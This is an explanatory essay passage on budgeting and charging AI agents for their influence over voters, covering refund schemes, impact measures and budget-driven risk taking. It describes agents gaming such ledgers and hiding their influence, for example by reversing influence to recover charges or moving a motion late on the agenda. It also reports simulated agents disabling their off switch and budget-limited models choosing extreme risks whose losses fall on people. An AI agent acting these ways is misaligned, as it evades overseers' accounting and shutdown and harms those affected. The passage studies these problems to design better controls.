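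An agent that belongs to somebody else can't share the account. If a supplier's agent is also lobbying the treasurer, Shapley's method would halve the charge for the association's agent because of a message that its operator may never see. A cautious operator could instead measure its own agent's effect alone and its added effect when the other agent also acts, and charge for the larger. The charge would be 0.8 in the first two rows of the table and 0.6 in the third. This method may overcharge the agent, but the agent couldn't avoid the charge by acting alongside an outsider.

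### Credit for lowering a probability

Refunding the charge when an agent reverses its influence would let it keep the results at no net charge. Suppose the agent raises the chance of approval from 0.1 to 0.9 on Monday and is charged 0.8. The treasurer signs the contract on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the agent persuades the treasurer that such contracts are a bad idea, which lowers the chance back to 0.1. With refunds, the total charge depends only on where the treasurer started and ended, so the agent gets its 0.8 back while the association still has the contract.

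Under Chen's scheme, an action that lowers the expected loss incurs no charge and earns no credit. This is sensible for losses, because a smaller loss is better for whoever bears it. A vote has no equivalent of a smaller loss, since making a yes less likely makes a no more likely. If the operator charged only for raising the chance of a yes, the agent could campaign against every motion without being charged.

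The operator should therefore ignore the sign of a change, as with Dahl's M. Turner and colleagues did so in their impact measure for another reason. If an agent would otherwise be shut down, avoiding shutdown increases its ability to achieve almost any goal. Penalising only decreases would not discourage this, and in their simulations an agent penalised only for decreases disabled its off switch. Krakovna and colleagues found the same in their 2018 experiments, but warned that penalising every change can also make it harder for an agent to improve things.

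For the association's agent, the main problem is that correcting the wrong date brings the total charge to 80, while leaving it alone would keep the total at 40. The operator could let a member of staff approve corrections and exempt those from the charge. It could also refund the charge for messages that the agent withdraws before anyone reads them, since an unread message has influenced nobody. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's ledger likewise refunds a reserved charge if the agent cancels the action.

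### How a budget changes what the agent does

Suppose the agent wants to win sixty votes for a motion. It could win them all by letter, and the operator would charge one per vote. It could also win forty of them without charge by placing the motion late on the agenda, after its opponents have gone home. With a large allowance, the agent might write all the letters, and the ledger would show 60. With an allowance of 20, it has a reason to move the motion and win only the other twenty votes by letter. The motion still gets sixty votes, but the ledger shows 20, so the smaller allowance has made the agent's influence harder to see without reducing it.

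In Chen's scheme, an action that fails before it reaches the gate can go uncharged. In a test on refunds, the AI model Kimi-K2.5 produced malformed commands about 36% of the time, by far the highest rate of any model. If the insurer counts these failures as safe outcomes and charges nothing for them, an unreliable model looks safer than a reliable one. Chen shows that the company running the agent then gains from more failures whenever the average toll exceeds the value of a successful action plus the cost of a failed one. There's no sign that Kimi-K2.5 failed in order to avoid charges, but a company that wanted to pay less could choose such a model.

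Chen's remedy is a fee for each failure, at least as large as the average toll. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler would charge any action the system can't identify at the highest rate among the types it might be. Either rule would help with letters the operator can't score, but not with the agenda unless the operator had thought of charging for it.

A budget can also change how much risk an agent takes. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) model an agent whose gains and losses change its budget, and which must stop when the budget reaches zero. In their example, an AI assistant can answer a person in three ways, and the budget is the person's remaining patience.

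| Answer | Possible results | Average | Average with a budget of 10 and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer has the best average outcome. But an agent with a budget of 10 can't lose more than 10, so a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 20. In the last round, it therefore chooses the extreme answer, and the person bears any loss beyond 10. With the same budget and many rounds left, the agent becomes too cautious and only asks for more detail, because if it ran out early, it would miss all the later rounds. With a large budget, it chooses the moderate answer.

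Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave language models a game with a starting budget of $1. In each round, a silver coin paid $1 for certain, and a golden coin won or lost $10 with equal probability. Over three rounds, the best strategy that starts with the golden coin ends with $6.88 on average, and the best that starts with silver ends with $6.50. Three reasoning models chose gold in the three-round game and silver in a ten-round game. They chose silver in the three-round game when told to answer quickly. Two models without reasoning chose silver in both games. The researchers call this a qualitative test, and it used only a few prompts and models from 2024 and 2025, so it shows that the behaviour can occur but not how often.

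The model doesn't fit the association's agent exactly, because the agent doesn't earn its allowance back by doing well. But if the operator deducted charges only after seeing the results, an agent with five votes left could send a letter that wins five hundred votes and lose only five. Chen's gate would block that letter because its estimated charge exceeds the balance. Even with the gate, if unused allowance expires in December, the agent has a reason to spend it on letters it wouldn't otherwise send.

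Larger penalties for bad results may not help. In Jarne Ornia and colleagues' model, an agent near the end of its budget already ignores any loss beyond what it has left. To rule out the worst result of the extreme answer, the person has to make the agent prefer another answer that can't lead to that result. Asking for more detail would be such an answer, but in many situations the agent doesn't have one.
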